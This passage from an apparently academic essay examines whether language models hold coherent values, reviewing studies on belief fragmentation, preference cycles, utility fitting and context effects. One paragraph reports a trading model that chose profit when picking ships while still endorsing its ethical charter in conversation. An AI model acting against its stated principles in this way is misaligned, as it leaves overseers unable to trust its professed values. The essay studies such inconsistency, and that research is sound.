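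Elga and Rayo answer the charge of triviality by requiring the situations in an access table to be broad. A table that covers much of a person's behaviour in a few rows describes a pattern, whereas one with a separate row for every question would only list the behaviour.

Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021), in *The Fragmentation of Belief*, go further and treat fragments as separate stores in the mind, whose existence experiments can test. In one experiment they cite, people read 13 messages about a warehouse fire. The fifth reported oil paint and gas cylinders in the room where the fire started, and the next withdrew the report. Of those who saw the correction, 90 per cent still referred to the paint or gas in later answers, for example by blaming toxic fumes on burning paint, even though over 90 per cent recalled the correction when asked. In another experiment, people guessed twice what percentage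 of the world's airports are in the United States. The average of a person's two guesses tended to be more accurate than either guess, and the benefit was larger when the guesses were three weeks apart. Bendaña and Mandelbaum infer that the guesses drew on different fragments, with partly independent errors.

Norby's cues could explain much of this. A question about fumes may remind people of paint, and a question about corrections may remind them of the correction. Two guesses could also differ because each is based on a random sample from one large memory. Neither experiment shows that whole groups of beliefs become active together, which is what the word "fragment" suggests.

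The best reply to Norby is to make that suggestion the theory's claim. Suppose the style of a hospice leaflet leads a model to advise the doctor to tell a kind lie. If the style has activated a fragment, the model should also become gentler about the vet and the teacher, including on questions that nobody used to identify the fragment. This prediction can fail, so the theory isn't trivial. With language models, we can also predict independently when a fragment will be active, because the context provides evidence about who is speaking. But the fragments may have no sharp boundaries. Bendaña and Mandelbaum themselves suspect that people's beliefs are organized in a way that falls somewhere between separate stores and a single web.

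### Premise 4

According to premise 4 of the sceptical argument, anything that holds incompatible values in different contexts has no coherent values. Lewis's old beliefs are a counterexample to the corresponding claim about belief, because each fragment was consistent and its beliefs fitted together well enough to guide him around the town. Similarly, someone who is strict about honesty at work and lenient at home could have one coherent set of values for each place. Premise 4 is true only if "coherent values" means a single set that covers every context. The sceptic can then conclude that a fragmented model has no single coherent set of values, which is a much weaker claim than that it has no coherent values.

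In *Fragmentation and the Preface Paradox*, Lai (2025) argues that the demand for consistency applies only to unified systems of belief. He discusses Anna, another writer who believes every claim in her book but expects an error somewhere. If her system of beliefs isn't unified, the demand doesn't apply to her, and Lai concludes that we have no basis for calling her beliefs inconsistent. That conclusion is doubtful, because her beliefs still can't all be true even if she is exempt from the demand. Similarly, fragmentation may explain why a model gives two doctors opposite advice about similar patients, but it doesn't make both pieces of advice right.

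How much this matters depends on where the boundaries lie. Users can easily allow for a model that is strict about honesty when giving medical advice and lenient when helping plan a surprise party. But if the boundary lies between two styles of writing, a doctor may get different advice about a patient depending on how the doctor phrases the question.

### Four explanations of the same answers

Premise 4 also assumes that we can recognise incompatible values when we see them. Suppose a log of a chatbot's conversations with doctors shows that it recommended the truth in about half of them and a kind falsehood in the rest. At least four explanations fit the log:

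- The model has two fragments, a strict one and a gentle one, and the style of the prompt activates one or the other.
- The model has one value, respect for what patients want to know, and about half the patients didn't want to be told.
- The model plays the part of whoever seems to be writing, but has a view of its own that it gives when it isn't playing a part.
- The answers vary at random.

An experiment could distinguish the two possibilities. Researchers would write the doctor's question in the style of an ethics lecture and in the style of a hospice leaflet. Each style would have one version in which the patient has asked to know everything and another in which the patient has asked not to be told. They would ask the model each of the four versions a hundred times. After each answer, they would ask it to set the lecture or leaflet aside and give its own recommendation. The table gives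 invented figures for the percentage of answers that recommend telling the truth.

| Explanation | Lecture, wants to know | Lecture, doesn't want to know | Leaflet, wants to know | Leaflet, doesn't want to know | Own recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragments | 95 | 95 | 5 | 5 | still depends on the style |
| One value | 95 | 5 | 95 | 5 | still depends on the patient |
| Role-play | 95 | 95 | 5 | 5 | the same in all four versions |
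| Random variation | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | about 50 in each version |

If the model has one value, its answer changes with the patient's wishes but not with the style. If it has fragments or is playing a part, its answer changes with the style but not with the wishes. An even split in every version suggests random variation, but it could also come from fragments that respond to something the experiment didn't vary. The researcher could check by asking about the teacher and the hopeless pupil in the same conversation. If the answer about the patient helps predict the answer about the pupil, the variation isn't simply random.

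Fragments and role-play are the hardest to tell apart. They give the same first answers because, as in Norby's example of the gold tooth, someone who accepts a claim for the sake of a conversation acts like a believer while it lasts. Norby thinks a belief normally guides behaviour across a much wider range of circumstances, so the test has to get the model to step out of its part. But a request to set the leaflet aside is also a new context, and it might activate another fragment. The researcher would have to vary the wording of the request and also the part, for instance by having the model write as a ship's surgeon or a strict nun. If the model gives the same recommendation each time it steps out of a part, however the request is worded, that is good evidence of one view behind the parts. If its "own" recommendation changes with the wording, fragments are the better explanation.

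These explanations have different consequences for the sceptic's argument. A model that changes its answers because it respects patients' wishes is acting on one coherent value. A model that is playing roles may also have coherent values behind them. Only fragmentation would mean that the model holds incompatible values. Random variation would suggest that it has no settled value on the question.

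### Joining the fragments

Lewis reported that his beliefs changed as soon as the fragmentation healed. He came to think that the street and the railroad both run roughly northeast–southwest. He gave up his old beliefs about their directions but kept the one his fragments had shared, that the street and the railroad are parallel.

Bendaña and Mandelbaum propose a general principle for such cases, called Merge. If something activates two inconsistent fragments at once, the mind combines them and either deletes the weaker belief or moves it to another fragment, where it is less likely to become active. They describe the principle as speculative, and allow that two fragments might instead be active together and then separate unchanged. They also cite an experiment in which people learned a list of objects and later learned a second list. Those reminded of the first list just before learning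 the second later misremembered many objects from the second list as belonging to the first, but not the other way round. This suggests that new information goes into whichever store is active when it arrives.

For a language model, the nearest equivalent would be a prompt that activates both fragments, such as one quoting the hospice leaflet and the ethics lecture and asking for a single recommendation. Next-word training doesn't guarantee that the model would reconcile them. It might follow whichever text gave the stronger cue, or imitate an author who reports both views and endorses neither. Even if it did reconcile them, an ordinary conversation doesn't change the model's parameters, so it would still have the same fragments when the next doctor asked. A lasting change would require further training, perhaps on texts whose authors address both considerations and decide between them.

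Joining fragments isn't always an improvement. Egan argues that people with unreliable ways of forming beliefs can benefit from keeping the results apart, so that errors don't spread to their other beliefs. If the evidence supports a claim, believing it in some contexts and suspending judgment in others is better than disbelieving it in every context, because at least part of the fragmented state responds to the evidence. He also mentions students who become convinced in a philosophy seminar that nothing causes anything. They may do well not to rely on that belief when they play billiards.

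One of the trading models that Baines and colleagues trained still endorsed its ethical charter in conversation after it had come to choose profit when picking ships. If these were two fragments, their separation limited the damage to one task. Making the model consistent would have been an improvement if the charter had prevailed, but if profit had prevailed, the model would have carried that motive into its other conversations.

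## Are a model's preferences consistent with one another?

If a model has one set of values, a single ranking should fit nearly all its choices. If it has fragments of several sets, fitting its choices should take a few rankings, and if its preferences have no structure, no ranking should do much better than chance. Researchers have looked for these patterns by giving models thousands of choices between two options.

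### From choices to a utility function

In a forced choice, the model must pick one of two options. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) described two states of the world to a model, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", asked which it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". This format stops the model from avoiding the question, but also from answering that neither option is better.

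Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the chooser prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if someone who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. When both conditions hold for a finite list of options, we can give each option x a number U(x), called its utility, so that the chooser prefers x to y exactly when U(x) > U(y). We can't do this if the preferences form a cycle. For example, someone might prefer telling a dying patient the truth to saying nothing, saying nothing to telling a comforting lie, and telling the lie to telling the truth. The utility of telling the truth would then have to be higher than itself.

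Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, also point out that if a model with cyclic preferences manages someone's money, a trading partner could exploit it. Suppose the model holds asset C, and prefers B to C, A to B, and C to A. It will pay a small fee to exchange C for B, another to exchange B for A, and a third to exchange A for C. It then holds C again, but has paid three fees.

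Models often answer the same question differently on different occasions, so researchers fit a formula for the probability of each choice. The Bradley-Terry model gives each option a score θ and sets

P(x over y) = exp(θx) / (exp(θx) + exp(θy)).

Options with equal scores each win half the time. An option one point ahead wins 73 per cent of the time, and an option two points ahead wins 88 per cent.

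Mazeika and colleagues used a Thurstonian model instead. It assumes that an option's utility varies from one choice to the next, following a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The main difference is that each option has its own variance. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, x wins 84 per cent of the time, but if both variances are 2, it wins only 69 per cent. Both models assume a single underlying ranking and treat departures from it as noise. Researchers find the parameters that best fit some of the choices, then check how well these predict the rest.

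### Evidence for a single ranking

Mazeika and colleagues tested 18 open and 5 proprietary models on 500 outcomes. The probability that a model's preferences among three randomly chosen outcomes formed a cycle fell as models became more capable, and it was below 1 per cent for the largest. Choosing at random between each pair would produce a cycle 25 per cent of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are cycles. A fitted utility function also predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent value systems emerge in language models as they grow.

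The rarity of cycles shows that these choices have some structure. It is weaker evidence of precise values, because three outcomes picked at random are often far apart in value. For example, the list includes both the kayak and an asteroid that devastates the Earth, and any chooser with a rough sense of good and bad would rank those two the same way every time.

The order of the options sometimes affected the answers. GPT-4o picked whichever option was labelled "A" when choosing between 3,000 dollars and a car. It picked 10,000 dollars over the car in either order, and picked the car over 1,000 dollars. Mazeika and colleagues interpret "always pick A" as a way to express indifference when the prompt doesn't include that option, so they averaged the answers over both orders. In support of this interpretation, they found that utility functions fitted the averaged answers much better.

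Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure with seven newer models and four kinds of outcome, including government policies and lives saved in different countries. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices on average. Zhou and Ackerman then had the models write essays, grant abstracts and other texts for a competition, and told them what the sponsor would fund if their entry won. Judges who didn't know the prize compared texts written for outcomes the model had ranked high with texts written for outcomes it had ranked low. They preferred the text for the high-ranked outcome in 51.2 per cent of decided cases, which is indistinguishable from chance. Urging the models to try hard, by contrast, produced the better text 76.8 per cent of the time.

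This shows that a model can rank outcomes consistently without working harder for the ones it ranks higher, so the rankings alone don't establish that it has goals. The rankings may still be real. A conscientious translator does equally good work for a client she likes and one she doesn't, and a developer might want a model to behave the same way.

### Improving an option step by step

Ajayi and colleagues objected that a ranking of a fixed list may not extend to new options. To test this, they took options from the list Mazeika and colleagues used and varied one feature of each over seven steps. In one of these "ladders", a human feels a faint flicker of contentment for ten minutes at step 1, is simply happy at step 4, and is happier than ever before at step 7. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the new versions, and GPT-5.5 checked whether each ladder ran from worse to better. Of 146 ladders, 100 passed.

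The researchers then compared every step of every ladder with the same 30 outside statements, 20 times each. Each ladder-statement pair gives a curve of seven win rates, which should never fall as the ladder's option improves. Ajayi and colleagues call this property strict monotonicity. The table shows two invented curves, in wins out of 20.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
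| Passes | 2 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 15 | 18 |
| Fails | 2 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 9 | 15 | 18 |

The second curve fails because of a single dip at step 5. In a real example from Ajayi and colleagues, GLM-4.5 Hybrid chose between ten minutes of happiness for a human and saving an alligator from death. It chose the happiness less often at step 4 than at step 3, and less often at step 7 than at step 6.

Across 16 model configurations, an average of 59.5 per cent of curves passed. The table gives the percentages for three sizes of GPT-5.4, with and without reasoning before answering.

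| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Standard | 41.3 | 58.6 |

Size didn't reliably help, since Mini did better than the larger Standard model in both conditions. Reasoning helped all three. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) also found that models satisfied the basic axioms of rational choice, including completeness and transitivity, more often with reasoning switched on. One exception was GLM-4.5 Hybrid, which passed on 79.5 per cent of curves without reasoning and 70.7 per cent with it.

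The models could rank the steps within a ladder, choosing the better of two steps 97.3 per cent of the time on average when they compared them directly. The failures occurred when they compared the steps with something else.

However, strict monotonicity makes models look less coherent than they are. A curve fails the test if it dips at any of its six steps. If each step independently had an 8 per cent chance of dipping, only about 61 per cent of curves would pass, which is close to the average that Ajayi and colleagues found. Models did much better on their less strict measures. The best-fitting curve that only rises or only falls explained 93 per cent of the variation in win rates, and 77.2 per cent of curves had a statistically detectable upward trend.

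They also fitted a formula that predicted choices from the step and the outside statement. Given one held-out trial in which the model chose the ladder option and one in which it didn't, the formula assigned that option a higher probability in the first trial 91.8 per cent of the time. With the steps shuffled, it did so only 66.4 per cent of the time. Knowing the step therefore makes a model's choice much easier to predict.

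Many dips may not be cycles, either. If an option beats the outside statement 20 times out of 20 and an improved version beats it 17 times, the model still prefers both versions to the statement. Its preferences form a cycle only if the improved version loses more often than it wins. Ajayi and colleagues report that most win rates were near 0 or 100 per cent, so a good share of the dips probably do fall below 50 per cent, but the strict score counts all dips equally.

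The strict test can also overstate a model's consistency. A model that always chose the outside statement would score 100 per cent, because its curve would be flat and so would never fall. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, 80.1 per cent, but its average curve was notably flat, and only 58 per cent of its curves had a detectable upward trend.

One result seems to bear on contradictory training text. Among models without reasoning, 38 per cent of curves passed for personal freedom and 40 per cent for religion, compared with 68 per cent for "life and species", which covers outcomes such as the alligator's rescue. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in their training text, which are greater about religion than about saving animals. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Only one of the 100 ladders concerned religion, three personal freedom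 and four life and species, so the difference could come from the wording of a few sentences.

Models may be more consistent when options differ in only a few measurable ways. Buchanan and Foster had twelve models choose between investments described only by expected return and risk. The choices were almost perfectly transitive, and the models reliably preferred an investment that was better in both respects. But moving an option within the list, or adding a third, clearly worse investment, could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two.

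### How several rankings can look like a cycle

Suppose that each time a model answers a question about the dying patient, it draws one of three views at random, with equal probability.

| View | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | truth | silence | falsehood |
| Discreet | silence | falsehood | truth |
| Consoling | falsehood | truth | silence |

Each view is transitive, but the majority preferences form a cycle, as they did for the three authors who ranked honesty, kindness and loyalty. Over many trials, the model chooses truth over silence, silence over falsehood, and falsehood over truth, each two thirds of the time, although every answer comes from a consistent ranking. This is known as Condorcet's paradox in voting theory.

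Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) argue in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* that the inconsistencies of real models often arise in this way. They describe a language model as a "parliament of thoughts", formed by training on text from millions of authors with incompatible values and on feedback from many annotators. They tested seven open models, all much smaller than the leading ones, on four sets of 50 items. Two sets called for judgment, one about which joke is funnier and the other about which of two people a runaway car should hit. The car scenarios came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about self-driving cars. The other two sets were factual, covering the populations of American cities and the half-lives of isotopes.

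Before fitting several rankings, Chawla and colleagues tested whether one noisy ranking could explain the choices. In a Bradley-Terry model, if x beats y at least half the time and y beats z at least half the time, then x must beat z at a rate at least as high as the larger of those two. In the example of the three views, truth should beat falsehood at least two thirds of the time, but it does so only a third of the time. They measured the average shortfall from this rule and compared it with the shortfall in 1,000 sets of choices simulated from one noisy ranking. The real shortfall was significantly larger in nearly all model-task combinations, and it remained when they held the wording and the order of the options fixed. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the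 old woman rather than the athlete.

The test excludes fewer models than Chawla and colleagues suggest. The rule holds if every option has the same amount of noise, but the Thurstonian model in *Utility Engineering* lets the amount differ. Suppose the average utilities rank the options A, B, C, but A's utility varies widely while B's and C's hardly vary. B can then beat C almost every time while A beats each of them only slightly more than half the time, which breaks the rule. A true cycle like the one about the athlete is harder to attribute to noise, because a cycle of majorities is unlikely in the long run under any Thurstonian model with independent noise.

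### Counting the rankings

Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of up to five rankings, which they call components:

P(x over y) = Σ πk [αk/2 + (1 − αk) BTk(x over y)].

Here πk is the probability of drawing component k, αk is the probability of choosing by coin flip, and BTk is the Bradley-Terry probability calculated from that component's scores. The formula has the same form as the one for predicting text from several sources, with rankings in place of authors. The effective number of components, exp(−Σ πk ln πk), summarises the result. It equals 3 for three components of equal weight and is lower when the weights are unequal. The Moral Machine answers, which came from many people, had components with weights of 59, 26 and 15 per cent, giving an effective number of 2.57.

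| Who chose | Moral dilemmas | Half-lives | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.18 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.11 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 3.03 |
| Crowd of humans | 2.57 | – | – |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 4.86 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

An asterisk marks an estimate whose fit didn't converge well. The highest estimates are also imprecise. On simulated data, the method recovered up to four components accurately but did worse with five. Since the model allowed no more than five, an estimate of 4.89 indicates little more than that there are many components.

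The human components are easy to interpret. The largest is a preference for sparing children and pregnant women, and the second is a preference for sparing law-abiding, high-status people such as doctors and executives. Gemma 4 31B had only one component, which resembled the largest human one. Gemma 3 12B had two, and neither matched a human component. One of them was a preference for sparing a pregnant woman but sacrificing a child in a pushchair.

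The results on the factual tasks cast doubt on the idea that components are rival values. Most of the models had several components for city populations, which are not a matter of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver, the 19th largest city in the United States, 41st in its main component and third in two others with a combined weight of 41 per cent. Chawla and colleagues call such persistent errors about particular items "structured confusion" and reserve "value pluralism" for the moral and aesthetic tasks.

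But the fitting method doesn't distinguish confusion from pluralism. It finds groups of choices that go together, and Chawla and colleagues label them as one or the other based on the subject of the questions. A model could be confused about moral dilemmas too, for instance by sometimes misreading which person the car would hit. Qwen 2.5 14B had more components for half-lives than for moral dilemmas, which would be surprising if components mainly reflected conflicting values. To show that a component is a set of values, researchers would have to show that it predicts something else. For example, a model that has just protected the executive over the child should become more likely to defer to status in an unrelated question. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent check of this kind, and suggest examining the models' written reasoning or internal activity.

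Several rankings can't be the whole explanation, either. Gemma 4 31B violated the rule for a single noisy ranking on moral dilemmas, but the mixture model still gave it only one component, so its inconsistencies must come from something the mixture doesn't capture. But when Chawla and colleagues predicted choices between held-out pairs, the mixture did as well as or better than a single ranking in most cases, with the largest gains on moral dilemmas and half-lives.

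### A stricter test of the mixture

A mixture of rankings can produce cycles, but only up to a point. Any ranking agrees with at most two of the three statements "x over y", "y over z" and "z over x", so for any mixture

P(x over y) + P(y over z) + P(z over x) ≤ 2.

The three views about the dying patient give three probabilities of two thirds, which add up to exactly this limit of 2. If a model always chose truth over silence and silence over falsehood, but chose falsehood over truth half the time, the sum would be 2.5, and no mixture of rankings could explain its choices.

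Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, used conditions of this kind to test five models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1. They wrote prompts that paired violations of seven moral principles, such as loyalty, fairness and care for people's physical safety, and asked which violation was worse. The five models, six levels of severity and two orders of presentation gave 60 sets of choices. They read the probability of each answer directly from the model, so there was no sampling noise.

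In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking matched the model's more probable answer for every pair. The model followed that ranking with a probability of at least 90 per cent on every pair in only 8 of those 36 sets. A mixture of rankings fitted only 13 of the 60 sets.

These results count against Chawla and colleagues' formula as an exact description, at least for these models. Drawing rankings at random can reproduce both a Bradley-Terry choice and a coin flip, so any probabilities the formula generates must pass the mixture test. But a mixture can still predict choices better than a single ranking does, even if it doesn't fit them exactly. The models also differed, and those in the moral test answered without reasoning.

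Wasson and colleagues found that reversing the order of the two sentences changed the ranking or the pattern of violations in 26 of 30 cases. For one set of sentences, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation in one order and as the second least bad in the other. Yet when the researchers averaged all twelve sets for each model, four of the five models appeared to have a neat ranking, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, this average ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate sets.

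Averaging can therefore create a ranking that no single set of answers has. *Utility Engineering* also averages over the order in which options are presented, which is a reason to be cautious about its results. Indifference explains why GPT-4o picks "A" when offered a car or 3,000 dollars, but it doesn't explain a firm ranking that almost reverses.

### Whether the findings conflict

Most of the results are compatible, because the researchers measured different things. Suppose a model chooses A over B 90 per cent of the time, B over C 90 per cent, and A over C 60 per cent, but chooses an improved version of A over C only 55 per cent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues would find no cycle, since the ranking A, B, C matches every majority. Chawla and colleagues would find a violation, because a single ranking with equal noise requires A to beat C at least 90 per cent of the time. Ajayi and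 colleagues would also find a failure, because improving A made the model less likely to choose it.

Mazeika and colleagues found that coherence rises with capability, but a later study by Ajayi and colleagues found no such pattern within the GPT-5.4 family. Both could be right, because the earlier study covered a much wider range of ability, from models with half a billion parameters to the best models of the time. Coherence might improve a great deal as very weak models become competent, and then depend more on reasoning and on how developers train the model.

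Studies also disagree about whether the remaining inconsistency is noise. The later evidence is stronger, and it shows that the order of the options, the wording of a step and confusion about particular items all produce systematic errors. Some models may also switch between rankings. The effect of context is less clear. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini hardly changed when the questions were placed within long software-engineering logs, but *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that fitted utilities shift when the same choice comes up within different tasks.

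The results give mixed support to the sceptical argument. Premise 3 says that a model has incompatible values that appear in different contexts. Chawla and colleagues found several rankings in most models, which fits the claim of incompatible values. However, they fitted the rankings to answers pooled over four versions of the prompt and both orders of the options, so their results don't show whether each ranking appears in its own context. A single ranking also explained the moral choices of Gemma 4 31B, apart from some inconsistency that additional rankings didn't explain either. That model, too, learned from text by people who disagree, so training on such text doesn't always give a model several rankings.

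### Does trust require a single set of values?

Ajayi and colleagues argue that trust requires coherent values, because people have to infer what an agent will do in new situations from what it has done before. The values must also be reasonable, meaning within the range a pluralistic society can accept.

Coherence can make unreasonable values more harmful. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's fitted utilities that the model would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. If such a bias varied at random, its effects might partly cancel out over many decisions. A coherent bias affects every decision in the same direction, though it is also easier to find and correct.

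Pluralists reply that a model shouldn't have a single ranking of moral values. Wasson and colleagues report that the philosopher Julia Haas and colleagues argue that a model with many users should accommodate several sets of moral commitments. But *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that because models can answer from incompatible moral perspectives, it is hard to establish whether they have any moral competence. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) tries to address both concerns. It starts from value pluralism and proposes structural conditions that a model's judgments should meet, whatever values its developers later choose.

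Pluralism also casts doubt on forced choice as a test. Someone may think that honesty and kindness both matter but can't be measured on a common scale. She might then think there is no fact about whether a painful truth is better than a kind falsehood, even if the truth were made slightly gentler. If an experimenter forces her to choose, she could pick the painful truth over the falsehood, and then the falsehood over the gentler truth, without making a mistake. Some of the dips on the ladders could be arbitrary choices like these. This defence works for comparisons between very different goods, such as a human's happiness and an alligator's life, but not for a model that changes its answer when two sentences swap places.

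How well pluralism fits with trust depends on its form. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) lists three proposed forms: a model can present several perspectives, adopt a particular one on request, or give each answer as often as people in some population would. The first two are compatible with the argument from trust, because a doctor who asks about a dying patient can predict that the model will set out the main views or apply the one she specified. The third is useful for simulating an opinion survey, but if a model gave advice this way, two patients in the same condition might get different advice because the model happened to draw a different ranking.

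## Do a model's expressed values survive a change of context?

According to premise 3 of the sceptical argument, a model's incompatible values each appear in their own context. To test this, researchers have to keep a question fixed and change something around it. They have repeated questions, reworded and translated them, asked for longer answers, asked for the opposite case, and placed the same choice inside different writing tasks, mostly without giving the model a persona. A different answer counts against coherence only if the change gives no reason for it.

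### Asking again

Zhang and colleagues, who surveyed the values of 106 models, also asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 the same questions five times each. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to a low 0.2. Both models answered consistently in mathematics, but when predicting which emoji went with a tweet, they answered more than half of the questions inconsistently. Zhang and colleagues call this inconsistency "swing". Each model still tended to return to a favourite answer, often a wrong one, and the researchers infer that the models have stable underlying preferences.

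A model's choice of emoji reveals little about its values, however, and a model could favour a wrong answer because it is bad at the task. The survey is better evidence, but it tested changes of situation rather than repetition. Zhang and colleagues placed 242 survey questions in 625 situations that differed in economic pressure, social norms, danger to the community and hierarchy. Social norms significantly affected eight of the ten measured values, and hierarchy affected six. Scores for power, stimulation and pleasure changed easily, while scores for concern for other people hardly changed. The prompts described a person's circumstances, so the models may partly have been answering on that person's behalf.

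Repetition can also show whether a model's values are coherent. In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2025) gave six models a 57-item questionnaire on 19 values. They repeated it 300 times for each of several prompts, with all the items in one session. People's answers to this questionnaire are correlated. For example, people who value independence tend to value novelty too, and to care less about conformity. Psychologists turn these correlations into a map on which values that go together lie close to each other, and for people the map is roughly a circle. Rozen and colleagues compared each model's map with one based on 53,472 people by calculating the sum of squared distances between the two, which is 0 for a perfect match.

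With plain instructions, this sum was between 0.42 and 0.92, depending on the model and the temperature. The researchers then added an instruction to answer as a person with one particular value, such as "obeying all rules and laws", and the sum fell to between 0.10 and 0.23.

The poor match under plain instructions is weaker evidence of incoherence than it seems. The human map comes from differences between people, but the models gave much the same answers in every run, which left little except noise to correlate. One person who filled in the form 300 times would probably produce a poor map too. The models' inconsistent answers to items that measure the same value are stronger evidence of incoherence. GPT-4 also ranked obedience to rules first and care for close others 18th out of 19 values, whereas people rank obedience 16th and care first.

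The second prompt came close to assigning a persona, but it named only one value. In five of the six models, scores for the other values declined smoothly with their distance from the named value around the circle. The models had therefore learned how people's values go together, as one would expect from the experiments of Joshi and colleagues, but they didn't organise their answers that way until the prompt named a value.

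### New wording and unrelated text

Early studies disagreed about whether models answer paraphrases of the same question consistently. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, wrote roughly 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics, including paraphrases, related questions and translations. They found that large models were at least as consistent as a group of 165 people across both paraphrases and related questions. The models were less consistent on controversial topics such as euthanasia than on uncontroversial ones such as Thanksgiving.

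Text unrelated to the question can have a larger effect. In *Stick to your Role!*, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024) had models exchange a few messages about grammar, a joke, a poem, history or chess before answering a values questionnaire. They ranked each model's ten values after each conversation and correlated the rankings, with 1 meaning that the order never changed. The most stable model, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, scored 0.84, and the chat version of Llama 2 70B scored 0.47, so the topic of an unrelated conversation could reorder the apparent values of some models of that generation.

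Models may change their answers partly because they copy from the prompt. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, placed an opinion about one subject before a survey question about another. For example, a statement in favour of neighbours who share one's language came before the question "How important is family in your life?" Models gave a sentence a higher probability as an answer merely because it had already appeared in the prompt, so a change of answer caused this way is not evidence of what a model favours. The effect was smaller in larger models, and switching off 2 to 4 per cent of the attention heads greatly reduced it.

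### Another language

Moore and colleagues found that large models were also relatively consistent across English, Chinese, German and Japanese. Mazeika and colleagues found that fitted utilities survived translation into seven languages. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025), however, reports little evidence that the moral concerns that predict whether a model will call an act permissible are the same in every language.

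The models' judgments varied by language but matched the values of native speakers only in some cases, so adaptation to those values doesn't explain the variation well. The models also chose actions more accurately in English, which suggests that the variation comes more from uneven ability across languages than from adaptation. Some of it may also come from the method, which relied partly on a separate dictionary of moral words for each language.

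### Short answers and long ones

Most tests of values require a letter or a number as an answer, but people often want several paragraphs from a chatbot. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, compared the values models express in short and long answers, using 1,360 everyday dilemmas in which each action has a list of associated values. In one, Emma must decide whether to make her health status public. Disclosing it is associated with honesty and courage, among other values, and withholding it with privacy and independence. They used each model's choices alone to estimate how strongly it favoured each of 301 values. They then asked the model for 5, 10 or 20 arguments about each dilemma, beginning with those that reflected its strongest preferences, and treated the values that came up early as preferred.

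The two sets of preferences were only weakly correlated in the models tested, which came from five families and had at most 9 billion parameters. Preferences inferred from 10 and from 20 arguments agreed better with each other than with those inferred from 5.

This is a good reason not to predict a model's essays from its multiple-choice answers. It is weaker evidence that the model has one set of values for choices and another for essays, because both measures are indirect. A choice to disclose counts in favour of every value on that side of the dilemma, so the method has to compare many dilemmas to separate honesty from love. The order of arguments in an essay may reflect which is easiest to state. And when Nair and Wang had models write their long answers ten times, the answers from some models, especially OLMo 7B, didn't agree well with each other, so they couldn't correlate strongly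 with the multiple-choice answers.

Models also answer differently when asked about particular cases rather than general statements. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) asked ten recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to rate statements about what matters in life. They compared these ratings with the models' responses to concrete conflicts, such as whether a government should put everyone under surveillance to prevent terrorism. In the concrete cases, tradition rose by an average of 0.78 points on a six-point scale relative to the other values, and kindness to people close by rose by 0.64. Both rose in all ten models. Conformity fell by an average of 0.99 points, with declines in nine of the ten models.

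These shifts needn't be contradictions. Someone can give tradition a low rating in general and still think a particular family should keep a particular custom. The 36 scenario templates also determined which customs were at stake and what people would have to give up to keep them, and other scenarios might have shifted the values in other directions.

### Asking for the opposite view

*VAL-Bench* is a more direct test of self-contradiction. Gupta, O'Shea and Barez built 114,745 pairs of prompts from sections of Wikipedia about controversies. In one pair, the first prompt asks the model to explain why it believes that sweatshops are a net negative for workers. The second asks why it believes that they are a necessary and even beneficial part of economic development. Another language model then rates how far the two responses agree, from −2 for complete disagreement to 2 for complete agreement.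 The overall score is

100 × (average rating + 2) / 4,

so a model that always argues whichever side the prompt suggests scores 0, and one that always takes the same side scores 100.

The pair gets a rating of 0 if the model refuses one prompt and 2 if it refuses both. Suppose that, out of ten issues, a model contradicts itself completely on five, is completely consistent on three, refuses both prompts on one and refuses one prompt on the last. The average rating is (−10 + 6 + 2 + 0) / 10 = −0.2, which gives a score of 45. A model that refused everything would score 100 without expressing any values.

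The table gives some of the results. The last column gives approximate results, calculated from the published figures, with every pair containing a refusal removed.

| Model | Score | Refused one prompt (%) | Refused both (%) | Score without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 68.8 | 30.4 | 15.1 | 71 |
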